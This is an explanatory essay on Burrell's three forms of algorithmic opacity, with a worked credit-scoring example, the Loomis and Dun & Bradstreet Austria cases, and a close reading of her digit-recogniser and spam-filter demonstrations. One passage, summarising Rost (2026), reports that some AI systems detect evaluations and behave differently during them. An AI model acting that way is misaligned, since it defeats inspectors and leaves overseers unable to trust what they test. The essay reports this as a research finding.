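# Burrell's three forms of algorithmic opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy and the complexity of machine learning

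## The 2016 paper and its question

Algorithmic opacity means that someone cannot tell how or why a computer system produced a given output from its inputs. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan, and the bank runs her details through a scoring program and refuses her. She knows most of the information that went into the program, and she knows the result, but she cannot find out how the program reached it. The clerk she telephones doesn't know either.

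A rejected loan applicant may not know why the bank turned her down for any of three reasons. The bank may know how its scoring program works but decline to tell her. It may give her the program's code, but she can't read it. Or she may show the code to a professional programmer who understands every line but still can't say why her application failed, because the program derived its numbers from many past loans and nobody wrote down a rule that covers her case.

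Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'*, published in *Big Data & Society* in January 2016, distinguished these three situations. It examined sorting and ranking systems that affect people's lives, including spam filters, card fraud detection, search engines, insurance and loan qualification, and credit scoring. *The Tyranny of Data?*, by Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), described automated credit scores as a standard input into the pricing of mortgages, car loans and unsecured credit. It also noted that several companies were trying out mobile phone, social media and browsing data for people with no financial history. An applicant to one of those companies might not know which data it used. Burrell's account covers such cases, since it recognises that people may know the inputs only in part, or not at all.

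Burrell worked at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley, and came to the subject from ethnography. Her book *Invisible Users* (2012) drew on fieldwork among young people in the internet cafés of urban Ghana, and she had also written about how fishers in Kerala use mobile phones. Her 2016 paper responded to a good deal of criticism of algorithms by lawyers and social scientists. These critics mostly treated opacity as corporate secrecy, which the law should end by making firms disclose their algorithms, and they seldom looked at the mathematics. Burrell thought this left out part of the problem, and she promised in her abstract an analysis that "gets inside the algorithms themselves".

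### Some vocabulary

Readers need five terms to follow Burrell inside the algorithm, and the example of an invented lender will introduce them. Suppose the lender has records of 10,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. These records are the training data. For every borrower, the lender has three features, or measured properties of the input: yearly income in tens of thousands, the number of missed payments, and the number of years at the current address. A program called the learner uses the records to set a weight for each feature, a number that determines how strongly the feature pushes the result up or down. It adjusts the weights until the weighted sums separate the repaid loans from the defaults about as well as they can. Suppose the final weights are 0.5 for income, −2 for each missed payment and 0.3 for each year at the address.

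A second program, the classifier, applies those weights to new people. The lender approves anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant who earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has lived in the same place for three years scores

$$0.5 \times 4 \;-\; 2 \times 1 \;+\; 0.3 \times 3 \;=\; 0.9$$

and the lender turns her down. Here anyone with the weights can explain the refusal. The missed payment cost her two points; one more year at her address would have brought her to 1.2 and got her the loan. So machine learning can produce a rule that a person can check on the back of an envelope. It gets harder when there are thousands of features, each nudging the score by a hair, and harder again when the model first blends the features into intermediate quantities that have no name in ordinary language.

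### The three forms

Burrell's first form of opacity is intentional secrecy, in which a corporation or state withholds what it knows about how a system works. It may want to protect a commercial advantage, or may fear that people who know the rules will game them. For example, spammers could avoid the words a filter penalises if they had the list. Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) is the best-known account of such secrecy.

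Her second form is technical illiteracy. Reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people do not have. Burrell pointed out that programming languages, unlike human ones, follow strict logical rules and tolerate no errors in spelling or grammar. This kind of opacity can arise without secrecy, since most of a lender's customers would not understand its source code even if the lender published it.

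The third form is intrinsic complexity. Burrell traced it to the way machine learning algorithms work, combined with the scale at which they must run to be useful. The algorithm optimises over many dimensions at once, and the resulting weights fit the data without matching the steps of a person's reasoning. She was thinking of systems with billions or trillions of examples and up to tens of thousands of properties per example. Even the people who built such a system cannot explain its output.

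Burrell complained that writers often conflate technical illiteracy with intrinsic complexity. The two are easy to confuse because a loan applicant can't understand the system in either case. A competent programmer can explain the refusal to her if the trouble is technical illiteracy, but if the trouble is the model's complexity, the programmer can explain only how the learner and the classifier work, not why her application was refused.

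That test is less clear in practice than in theory. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, credit Burrell with the underrated point that opacity can belong to users as well as to systems, but they question the word "illiteracy". They observe that some people are competent to understand a given model in principle but still cannot do it, because it has too many nodes and weights for anyone to get through, or because the developer retrains it within weeks and the review is out of date before it is finished. These people are not illiterate. Burrell's definition of complexity would probably cover them, since it includes scale, but their difficulty is a lack of time, which is different from a calculation having no humanly readable steps.

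### Why the form has to come first

Burrell distinguished the three forms of opacity for a practical purpose. She argues that they have different causes, so a remedy that removes one form may leave another in place. Anyone who wants to prevent harm therefore has to identify which form is present before choosing a remedy.

Suppose a court orders the bank to publish its loan-scoring program. The program is no longer secret, but the applicant cannot read it. Suppose she then takes an evening class in programming, or a newspaper hires a reporter who can read code. Now somebody can follow the program, which is a short routine for multiplying and adding, plus an enormous table of weights. If the model is complex, both remedies have worked, but she still does not know why the bank refused her.

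| Form | Cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A company or state deliberately withholds the system's workings | Disclosure, or inspection by independent auditors where the owner has a case for confidentiality |
| Technical illiteracy | Most people cannot read or write code | Wider teaching of programming; journalists who can read code and explain it |
| Intrinsic complexity | A model optimised over many dimensions does not reason in steps that people can interpret | Simpler models; keeping machine learning out of some critical uses; testing the outputs for discrimination |

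The pairing of forms with remedies is less strict than a table would make it seem. An independent auditor who can read code can overcome both secrecy and technical illiteracy, at least on the applicant's behalf. Burrell wrote of the forms that may be "coming into play in a given application", which allows for two or three at once. Her argument holds as long as some remedies for one form don't work for another, and the court order is a clear enough example.

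Burrell asks for the diagnosis first, but secrecy gets in the way. From outside the bank, nobody can tell whether the scoring program holds three weights or three million. The bank has some reason to let people assume the larger number, since complexity sounds like a better excuse for not explaining than unwillingness. In practice, somebody may have to break the secrecy before anyone can find out whether the other two forms are present. The distinction still holds, but disclosure will often have to come first, even where it will not be enough.

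### Reading exercises instead of products

Burrell faced the same obstacle in her own research. She wanted to examine the mathematics of socially important classifiers, but the companies that ran them would not show her the code. She relied instead on the computer science literature, companies' public statements about their practices, and some hands-on testing and altering of code, which she called a "lightweight code audit". An audit is an examination of a system by people outside its development team, who read its code or test its behaviour. The code Burrell used came from programming exercises in computer scientist Andrew Ng's machine learning course on Coursera, an online teaching platform. In one exercise students build a recogniser of handwritten digits, and in another they build a spam filter.

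Burrell thought course exercises could be informative about systems like a bank's credit scoring because the exercises are toy versions designed for students to understand. Their code is short and open, and anyone who has taken the course can read it, which removes both secrecy and technical illiteracy. Any remaining opacity must come from the way such models work, and a full-size commercial model of the same type should have at least as much of it. In this sense, she considered the remaining opacity fundamental.

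This reasoning is sound but limited. Burrell defines the third form of opacity by both the characteristics of the algorithms and the scale at which people apply them. A course exercise has the first with hardly any of the second, so it serves as an experimental control. The exercises can therefore show that scale is not the whole cause, but not how much scale adds or what happens when dozens of engineers patch a system over several years.

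They also reveal nothing about a particular lender. The bank in the example may use a scorecard with a dozen weights, in which case its customers face secrecy and perhaps technical illiteracy, but not the complexity of machine learning. The word "fundamental" also risks overstating the finding. If Burrell could find no humanly readable account of two small models in 2016, that is evidence about those models and the tools then available. It doesn't establish that no such account exists, and no amount of inspecting the weights could settle that question.

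### Uptake

Readers took up the scheme quickly. On 18 February 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher published a blog exposition, *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), in which he admitted conflating the three forms in his own work. He renamed them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and used credit scoring and no-fly lists as examples. The new labels are handier than Burrell's, but they shift the meaning slightly. Danaher attributed intrinsic opacity to a fundamental mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world, and "intrinsic" suggests a property the algorithm has at any size, whereas Burrell had made scale part of the definition. He also assumed that people mostly know how the data about them arises, because their own activities produce it, but Burrell had counted unknown inputs as part of the problem. The lenders' experiments with phone and browsing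 records support her on that point.

Citation counts are a rough measure of the article's reach. Exaly, a citation index, lists 1,074 citations for it, the second most of any article in *Big Data & Society*, after a 2014 article on big data and paradigm shifts with 1,240. The count is undated, but the ranking includes articles from 2021, so it dates from that year or later. Rankless, in its 2026 profile *Jenna Burrell*, lists about 6,100 citations for all 41 papers under her name. That total may count other people's work, since one of the 41 is a 1972 study of guidance hardware for a launch vehicle.

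People do not always cite the article for its three-way distinction. *Signaling Transparency in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from 108 journal articles to map the works that business scholars rely on when writing about AI transparency, and groups references that tend to appear together. Burrell's article is in a cluster on bias and power, with work on discrimination and the undisclosed use of personal data, rather than in the cluster on explaining AI. Philosophers have kept closer to the three-way distinction. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) presents her three sources of opacity alongside rival classifications from the philosophy of science.

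The argument about remedies is also still in use. Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explicitly borrows it and applies it to the institutions that oversee algorithms instead of the algorithms themselves. The paper compares six arrangements, ranging from sentencing tools in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Rost keeps secrecy almost unchanged, as the kind of opacity that forced disclosure can cure. Rost splits complexity into two categories, one for regulators with more systems than they can review and one for fields with no reliable method of verification, and includes technical illiteracy in both.

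Rost then adds three sources of opacity that Burrell did not include. The first is the translation of legal norms into technical standards, and the second is companies writing, running and judging their own tests. The third is AI systems that detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, so an inspector with full access to a system's weights may still not know what it will do in use. Burrell's spam filters and credit scores did not pose this third problem, since a credit model computes the same score whether or not an auditor is watching. Rost rated the six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for others to check.

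## Secrecy and technical illiteracy

A lender that keeps its scoring program secret can usually give one of two acceptable reasons that Burrell identifies, protecting itself from competitors or preventing people from gaming the program. Search engine companies also fear gaming, because search engine optimisers make a living by moving their clients' pages up the results. Burrell took a third, unstated motive from Frank Pasquale, who suspected that some firms, especially in finance, keep their methods obscure to avoid regulation.

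These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A firm with something to hide will also cite competition and the risk of gaming, because courts and legislators respect those reasons. Much of the later argument about secrecy concerns how to tell whether a firm's stated reason is its real one.

### Ways around secrecy

The most direct remedy for secrecy is to publish the code, by law if necessary. A system can still work after its code is published, even when people try hard to beat it. Burrell's example was SpamAssassin, a spam filter whose code is open to everyone, including spammers. Pasquale accepted that publication would make some algorithms useless, and for those he proposed a trusted auditor who would read the code on the public's behalf and keep it confidential. Such an audit would tell a rejected loan applicant that someone competent had checked the program, but not why it turned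 her down.

Researchers can also test a system without its code by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one respect and comparing the results. With the invented lender, a tester who resubmits the refused applicant's details with four years at her address instead of three gets an approval. If the tester changes only the income, from 40,000 to 41,000, the score is 0.95 and the lender still refuses; at 42,000 the score reaches 1 and the lender approves. From enough pairs like these, the tester could work out how the lender weighs income against years at an address. But the tester will find only the features she thinks to vary, and she has to submit false applications, which a lender may treat as fraud.

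### The gaming defence

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, ask how often disclosure would lead to gaming, which they define narrowly as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. An applicant who learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time is not gaming, because she has become a better borrower. If a screening program wrongly marks women down, a woman who removes signs of her sex from her CV is not gaming either, because she has corrected the program's mistake.

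On their account, disclosure causes serious gaming only if four conditions all hold. The criterion must be a loose proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosed information must concern something that people can change, and the change must be worth the effort or expense. Finally, the change must improve the result without making the person more deserving.

A spam filter that penalises particular words meets all four conditions, since a spammer can easily swap a word and the message is still spam. The lender's criteria mostly don't meet them. Applicants can't easily add three years to their time at an address, and a person who stops missing payments is probably a safer borrower. The gaming defence is therefore much stronger for the spam filters Burrell had in mind than for much of credit scoring, where it is weak.

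Cofone and Strandburg add that better criteria are usually harder to game. If a charity hires anyone who has volunteered for ten hours, uncommitted applicants may do the hours just to look committed, but few would volunteer ten hours a week for five years to get the job. Some accurate criteria are still easy to game. Going to a gang's secret meeting place identifies someone as a member very accurately, until the gang hears that the police are watching it and moves.

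They are almost as sceptical about trade secrets. The law normally lets competitors take a product apart or invent the same thing independently, which limits how long a secret lasts. But a scoring system never goes on sale, and its results are scattered among thousands of applicants. Only the lender holds the repayment records, which it may have collected cheaply in the course of business. The secret can therefore last longer than the lender needs to recover its investment. When a public agency commissions a system, the contract price should already cover the development.

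Cofone and Strandburg attribute the popularity of weak defences of secrecy to a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot easily observe. A client who pays a lawyer by the hour is in this position. In their account, the public is the principal, and the people who design, buy and run decision systems are its agents. The agents save money by neglecting errors that affect other people, and secrecy hides the neglect. Disclosure also exposes the agents to lawsuits and embarrassment, while its benefits go mostly to others, so they will tend to exaggerate its dangers, even without bad intent.

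It is easier to see a court or a benefits office as the public's agent than to see a private lender as one. Cofone and Strandburg argue that discrimination and consumer law make lenders the public's agents for certain purposes, but a law can restrain a business without making it anyone's agent. The argument doesn't require lenders to be agents, only that they know more than outsiders do and don't bear all the consequences of their own mistakes.

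### Error patterns as evidence

Because outsiders cannot observe the agent's effort, Cofone and Strandburg would make the owners of important decision systems publish an error profile, which shows how often the system wrongly denies people a benefit and how often it wrongly grants one, for each social group. The profile would not help anyone cheat the system and would be of little use to competitors. It can also show differences between groups that an overall error rate hides. In one of their examples, a system with an overall error rate of 10 per cent is right 97 per cent of the time for one group and 65 per cent for another. These figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22 per cent of the applicants.

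For Cofone and Strandburg, how much more the owner must disclose depends on the system's error profile. If the system is accurate for every group, there is little reason for suspicion, and a commercial owner's claim to trade secrecy is at its strongest. If it errs often in both directions, there is hardly any innovation to protect, and they would nearly always require extensive disclosure. In the difficult cases between these two, strong disparities between groups or a lopsided pattern of errors should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure, which means that the owner must reveal more unless it can justify the pattern. The owner might begin by disclosing the sources of the training data and the system's objective, and show the finer details only to an auditor or a court. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret system that people could game if they knew how it worked is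 sometimes the best available, because one that is harder to game would cost too much.

The presumption has to be rebuttable, because a disparity can come from arithmetic as well as from neglect. Suppose a tool rates two groups of 100 defendants. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it rates high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those it rates low risk. It rates 50 people in the first group high risk, and 20 in the second. Then 20 of the 60 people in the first group who do not reoffend were rated high risk, or 33 per cent, against 8 of 72 in the second, or 11 per cent. People who do not reoffend are therefore three times as likely to be rated high risk in the first group, even though a given rating corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both.

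A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to guess part of its error profile. Cofone and Strandburg would accept estimates made by the best available methods. If there are no such estimates, they would compare approvals and refusals across groups and count the missing error profile against the owner.

### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used in sentencing, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost describes it as a statistical model that anyone with statistical training could assess if given access. If Rost is right, the obstacle is secrecy, and disclosure would remove it. Rost also cites research in which COMPAS did only marginally better than untrained volunteers, though this doesn't prove that the model is simple, since a complicated one can also predict badly. The news organisation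 ProPublica, which Rost also cites, found that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Cofone and Strandburg treat that pattern as a strong sign of a principal-agent problem.

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to eluding an officer and no contest to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Citron's *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* explains that Loomis knew his score but not how the company behind COMPAS had calculated it, and that he argued it was unfair to rely on a score he could not examine or challenge.

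The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016, six months after Burrell's article appeared. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the vote was 7–0, and the tool's developer refused to disclose the algorithm and said he had not designed it for sentencing. The court held that a judge may consider the score if other, independent factors support the sentence. It also required written warnings. According to eDiscovery Daily Blog, one must inform the sentencing judge that the company has cited the tool's proprietary nature as grounds for withholding how it weighs the factors. This warning may make judges more careful, but it doesn't let a defendant check how the score was calculated.

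### A phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025 concerned a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as inadequate. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest.

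CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her more, and the agency challenged the order in court. The court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information she had received showed her to have very good credit standing, although the agency's actual assessment had led the operator to reject her. It asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

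The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A company that pleads trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court resembles Pasquale's trusted auditor but has legal powers. This procedure also meets Cofone and Strandburg's main complaint, because the company no longer judges its own claim.

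The Court of Justice also decided what counts as an explanation. An expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have had to list scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied". Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The complexity of its calculations did not excuse the agency from the duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

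The invented lender could write such an explanation in one sentence, such as "With one more year at your address, or 2,000 more in yearly income, we would have approved your loan." An applicant can understand this without reading code, and it reveals little of the scoring method. But the lender chooses which changes to mention, and the applicant cannot check that what it says about them is true. CK had already received information that did not match how she was treated.

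Under the judgment, the applicant in effect gets a plain explanation, while an authority or judge gets the secret material and can compare the two. This protects people who complain or sue. But technical illiteracy is also a problem in court, since judges usually cannot read scoring code either, and the Vienna court had to appoint its expert for that reason.

### Who can read the code

On technical illiteracy, Burrell observed that good code must be readable by people as well as runnable by a machine, because somebody will later have to repair or extend it. Programmers therefore choose descriptive variable names, such as "missed_payments" rather than "x2", add comments that the machine ignores, and prefer the simpler of two ways to write the same thing. These habits help colleagues but do little for an applicant who has never seen a program. To help such people, Burrell looked to wider education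 in computational thinking and to journalists with the skills to examine algorithms and report on them.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, agree that an organisation can share all its code and documents without becoming transparent if the relevant audience cannot understand them. They add that the audience must be critical, meaning that it has to care enough to ask questions. They note that guidelines for the proper use of models have existed since at least 1990 but did not prevent failures such as the mistakes in bidding for Britain's West Coast rail franchise, which forced the government to cancel the award. Education would give people the ability to question an algorithm but not the time or the inclination. Journalists have both when a story affects many readers, but a case such as one woman's car loan seldom does.

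Even a capable and interested audience may be unable to change anything. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) set out ten limits of transparency and argue that seeing inside a system is different from being able to govern it. An organisation can hide important facts by releasing too much material. Exposure may not shame a powerful industry into better conduct, and they give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on what it reveals. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people and institutions connected to it, than only inside the code.

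This is a strong argument that disclosure is not enough, but a weaker argument against requiring it as a first step. CK's right to information was of some use because she could take it to court, but the court was able to notice the mismatch in her case only because the agency had told her something.

### Opacity for different users

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object that Burrell concentrates on how systems work internally and neglects what users want to know. In their view, whether a system is opaque depends on the user's purpose, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. Neuroscientists who study vision may find a deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple computing units, more transparent than a set of explicit rules, because the network shows how a brain-like system could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants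 to know how mutations cause a disease may find a neural network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, because neither reveals the mechanism.

Facchini and Termine distinguish access, link and semantic opacity. Access opacity means that users cannot access or understand the parts of the system that matter to them. It can result from the designers' disclosure policy, the user's lack of knowledge or the system's complexity. Facchini and Termine relate these causes to Burrell's three forms, so her whole scheme fits within access opacity. Link opacity means that a model predicts an outcome without showing what causes that outcome. Semantic opacity means that users may be unable to interpret what the model has learned.

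Link opacity can affect even the invented lender's customers. Suppose the lender publishes its three weights and the applicant works out her own score of 0.9. She may still ask why years at an address should count at all. The weight of 0.3 reflects a pattern in old loans, but it doesn't show whether a settled life makes people repay or whether people who stay put tend to have more savings. None of Burrell's three forms covers this question, which can arise without secrecy, difficult code or a complex model.

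Burrell's second form, technical illiteracy, accounts for part of the objection because it depends on the reader. A programmer can understand code that baffles an applicant. But the only knowledge Burrell considered was the ability to read and write code, and she left the user's purpose out of her definition. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs different information from a regulator who is looking for discrimination. In Burrell's defence, she was writing about people whom classifiers sort, whereas Facchini and Termine devised link opacity for scientists who use models to study the world.

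### AI models that explain code

Under Burrell's remedies for technical illiteracy, a person had to either learn to read code or find a human who could. A loan applicant who has the lender's code can now paste it into an AI model and ask what the code does. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which people who were not expert programmers used plain-language descriptions to understand and repair AI-written code, especially when the descriptions explained the jargon and showed what the code does as it runs.

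The reader now depends on the explainer's accuracy. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites an early evaluation in which Codex, an OpenAI model for code, explained programs correctly 67.2 per cent of the time. Current models are far better, but a person who can't read the code will have trouble catching the mistakes they still make. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* cites evidence that explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations are wrong.

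Knowing how to program is only a partial safeguard against opacity. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well people understood short logical statements, written by AI models, about what a piece of Python code should guarantee when it finishes, and how comments of varying quality affected that understanding. According to its title, programmers judged the statements poorly and were overconfident in their judgments.

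A pleasant explanation can also make people think they have understood more than they have. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), researchers gave programmers either Python's standard error messages or versions rewritten by a language model. Participants found the rewritten messages more readable and less demanding, but the researchers warn that explanations that feel clearer may still fail to help people fix the code. A refused applicant has a different task from these programmers, but she also has difficulty telling whether a clear explanation is correct.

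She can reduce her dependence by asking for a test as well as a summary. If the lender has disclosed the code and the weights, the AI model can rerun her application with four years at her address instead of three to show whether the decision changes. If the lender offers its own chatbot instead, she faces Cofone and Strandburg's problem again, because she is relying on an explainer chosen by the firm whose decision she wants to question.

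## Two small models that resist explanation

Burrell's first demonstration is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. As she describes it, the network receives a picture 8 pixels wide and 8 pixels high, so its input is 64 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. These feed into 25 nodes, called the hidden layer because it lies between the input and the output. The hidden nodes feed into ten output nodes, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose node produces the highest number. Every pixel connects to every hidden node, and every hidden node to every output. Each connection has its own weight, so the number of weights is

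$$64 \times 25 + 25 \times 10 = 1{,}850$$

This leaves out the bias terms, which are constants that the hidden and output nodes add to their sums.

The course exercise seems to have used larger pictures than Burrell describes. *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), a blog post that works through the exercise, uses 5,000 images of 20 by 20 pixels, which gives the network 10,250 connections. Burrell may have simplified the network for her readers or made a mistake. Her argument still holds, since a network with over five times as many connections is no easier to follow.

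### Inside the digit recogniser

A hidden node multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It then squeezes the sum $z$ into the range between 0 and 1 with the function

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which turns a sum of 2 into 0.88 and a sum of −2 into 0.12. The output nodes do the same with the 25 numbers they receive. Anyone with a calculator could check a single step.

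The learner starts with small random weights, between −0.12 and 0.12 in the blog post. It runs the training images through the network and compares the ten outputs with the right answer, which for a handwritten 5 is 1 at the node for 5 and 0 at the other nine. Then it works backwards to estimate how much each hidden node contributed to the errors, and adjusts all the weights to make the errors smaller. After 40 rounds, the network in *Neural Networks Learning* classified 94.8 per cent of its training images correctly.

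Since a hidden node has one weight for each pixel, a programmer can display its weights as a picture, with light squares for high values and dark squares for low ones. The picture shows which pattern of ink the node responds to most strongly. A person explaining how she tells a 7 from an 8 might mention a bar across the top, a diagonal or two closed ovals. Burrell looked for such shapes in the pictures of her 25 nodes but found only blotches.

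Burrell had no reason to expect individual nodes to match shapes that people have words for, because the learner adjusts them only to reduce the total error. A node may supply a little evidence about several digits at once, which is useful only in combination with the other 24.

A second run on the same images produces different pictures, because it starts from different random weights. Starting every hidden node with the same weights wouldn't solve this, because the nodes would all compute the same number, receive the same correction and stay identical. The programmer's settings also affect the pictures. In the blog post, ten rounds of training with a mild penalty on large weights gave an accuracy of 82.74 per cent on the training images, while 200 rounds with no penalty gave 100 per cent and different pictures. So it would be wrong to assume that the training images alone determined a particular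 blotch.

*Neural Networks Learning* describes the hidden nodes in the same exercise as corresponding roughly to detectors of strokes and other patterns, rather than as blotches. Erhan (2009) also reported that the first-layer weights of networks trained on digits often look like stroke detectors. But the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown got a different result from another small network, with 13,002 weights and biases. It hoped to find little edges in the first layer, but the weights looked "almost random", with some loose patterns.

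Some of this disagreement must come from differences in training, and some from how readily the viewer sees a pattern. None of these sources reports a test of whether people can predict a node's behaviour from its picture, which would be fairer than judging the picture by eye. Burrell's pictures are good evidence about her own network, but they don't show that digit recognisers in general lack readable parts. Later researchers found readable features in much larger networks. Even a clear stroke detector would explain only part of the network's answer, which also depends on how the ten output nodes weigh it against everything else.

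Burrell concedes that human character recognition is opaque too. People read a 7 at a glance, and when they explain how by describing its bar and diagonal, the explanation may have little to do with what their brains did. The digit recogniser is therefore a weak basis for criticising machines, since people can't explain how they recognise digits either. Spam is a better example, because people can usually say why an email looks like a fraud.

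### The spam filter

The second demonstration comes from another exercise handout in the same course, *Programming Exercise 6*. It uses a "bag of words", a method that records which words occur in an email and ignores their order. The program first puts the text in lower case, replaces every web address with "httpaddr", and cuts words down to their stems, so that "discounted" and "discounting" both become "discount", and "please" becomes "pleas". It then checks the email against a dictionary of 1,899 words, each of which occurs at least 100 times in the collection. Each dictionary word is a feature, with the value 1 if the word is in the email, however many times it occurs, and 0 if it isn't.

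The emails come from a public collection that the makers of the SpamAssassin filter began assembling in 2002. It holds 6,047 messages, about 31 per cent of them spam. The exercise uses 4,000 of the messages for training and 1,000 for testing.

The learner is a linear support vector machine, which fits weights that put the spam on one side of a boundary and the legitimate mail on the other, with as wide a gap as possible. The programmer decides how heavily to penalise messages that end up on the wrong side. The handout illustrates this with a scatter of points that includes one stray. With a light penalty, the boundary runs through the natural gap and misclassifies the stray. Making the penalty a hundred times heavier produces a boundary that classifies every point correctly but no longer looks like a natural fit.

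Burrell mistakenly described this method as essentially linear regression. Linear regression predicts a quantity and counts any distance from the target as an error. If spam has the label 1 and an obvious spam message scores 3, fitting the regression pushes that score down toward 1. A support vector machine counts no error for that message, because it is well on the correct side of the boundary. Both methods do use a weighted sum, which is the part Burrell's argument depends on.

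Burrell printed the weights that her filter had learned, including these five:

| Word stem | Weight |
|---|---|
| our | 0.500810 |
| click | 0.464474 |
| dollar | 0.323674 |
| pleas | 0.259571 |
| Nigeria | −0.001861 |

A positive weight pushes an email towards the spam folder. Few people would guess that "our" pushes harder than "dollar", or that "Nigeria", which many people associate with email fraud, has almost no effect. The weight for "please" is about 139 times as large as the weight for "Nigeria" and pushes in the opposite direction.

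The filter scores an email much as the invented lender scores an applicant, but it also adds a constant called the intercept, and it marks the email as spam if the total is above zero. Burrell's paper gives no intercept, so the following sums assume one of −0.5 purely for illustration. An email whose only dictionary words are "dollar" and "pleas" scores

$$0.323674 + 0.259571 - 0.5 = +0.083$$

and goes to the spam folder. Without "pleas" it scores

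$$0.323674 - 0.5 = -0.176$$

and reaches the inbox. Politeness decided the matter here, but in another email it might not. One that contains "our", "click" and "dollar" scores 0.789 without "pleas" and 1.049 with it, and is spam either way. The weight of a word therefore doesn't reveal whether that word made the difference to a particular email.

Burrell tried the real filter on a scam email sent in the name of Alice Walton, the Walmart heiress. The filter caught it, but let it through after she removed the word "please" and the references to money. A human reader would probably still have been suspicious of a billionaire they had never met. Burrell also tested a genuine email from a friend in Ghana, which the filter correctly passed.

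Burrell concluded that people and the filter detect spam differently. People recognise the genre of the letter from a stranger with a fortune to share, and they know how such a fraud works. The filter only adds up many small weights and has no representation of the fraud as a whole.

### Short lists of reasons

The handout suggests that students look at the words with the largest positive weights to understand how the filter works. Its own list begins with "our", "click", "remov", "guarante" and "visit". Burrell thought such a list could mislead people. The list is short, and the filter may classify an email based on dozens of words that aren't on it. It also leaves out every word with a negative weight, although those words keep a legitimate email that mentions dollars from being marked as spam.

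Some of the top entries aren't really words. One is "nbsp", the code for a space on a web page. Another is "basenumb". The same program turns "EC2" into "ecnumb", so "basenumb" is probably "base" followed by a number, as in base64, a common way to encode emails. A person who reads down the list will notice "guarante" and "dollar", feel that the filter thinks much as she does, and skip the rest.

Burrell's everyday example was Gmail. In *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder*, Czajka (2012) announced for Google that Gmail would show a brief explanation at the top of each spam message, which Google hoped would help people learn about scams. Burrell objected that one line can't adequately explain a sum over thousands of features, and that it may falsely reassure people that they know why the filter acted.

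Gmail still shows explanations for why it filed a message as spam. The email industry blog Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2025) collected nine of them from a month of spam. One is that the message resembles others that Gmail had identified as spam. The blog remarks that this doesn't explain what was wrong with those other messages. A reader commented that, for several emails, the explanation was that he had reported them as spam himself. He was sure he hadn't, and guessed that Gmail had filed them as spam because he had stopped opening them. This is one person's recollection, but if he is right, the explanation was false as well as incomplete.

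Burrell's criticism doesn't apply equally to all nine. One is that the user unsubscribed from the mailing list, and if Gmail applies a simple rule in such cases, that may be the whole explanation. Gmail also doesn't rely mainly on word counts. Kumaran lists other signals in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*: the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users mark as spam. The spam exercise removes the headers, which contain much of this information, so it models at most one part of a modern filter.

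### Whether a linear model is opaque

Machine learning researchers usually count linear models as transparent, so many would be surprised to find a linear classifier offered as an example of opacity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still treats the linear models it compares as decomposable, meaning that a person can understand each part separately, because each feature has a single weight whose size and sign show its contribution.

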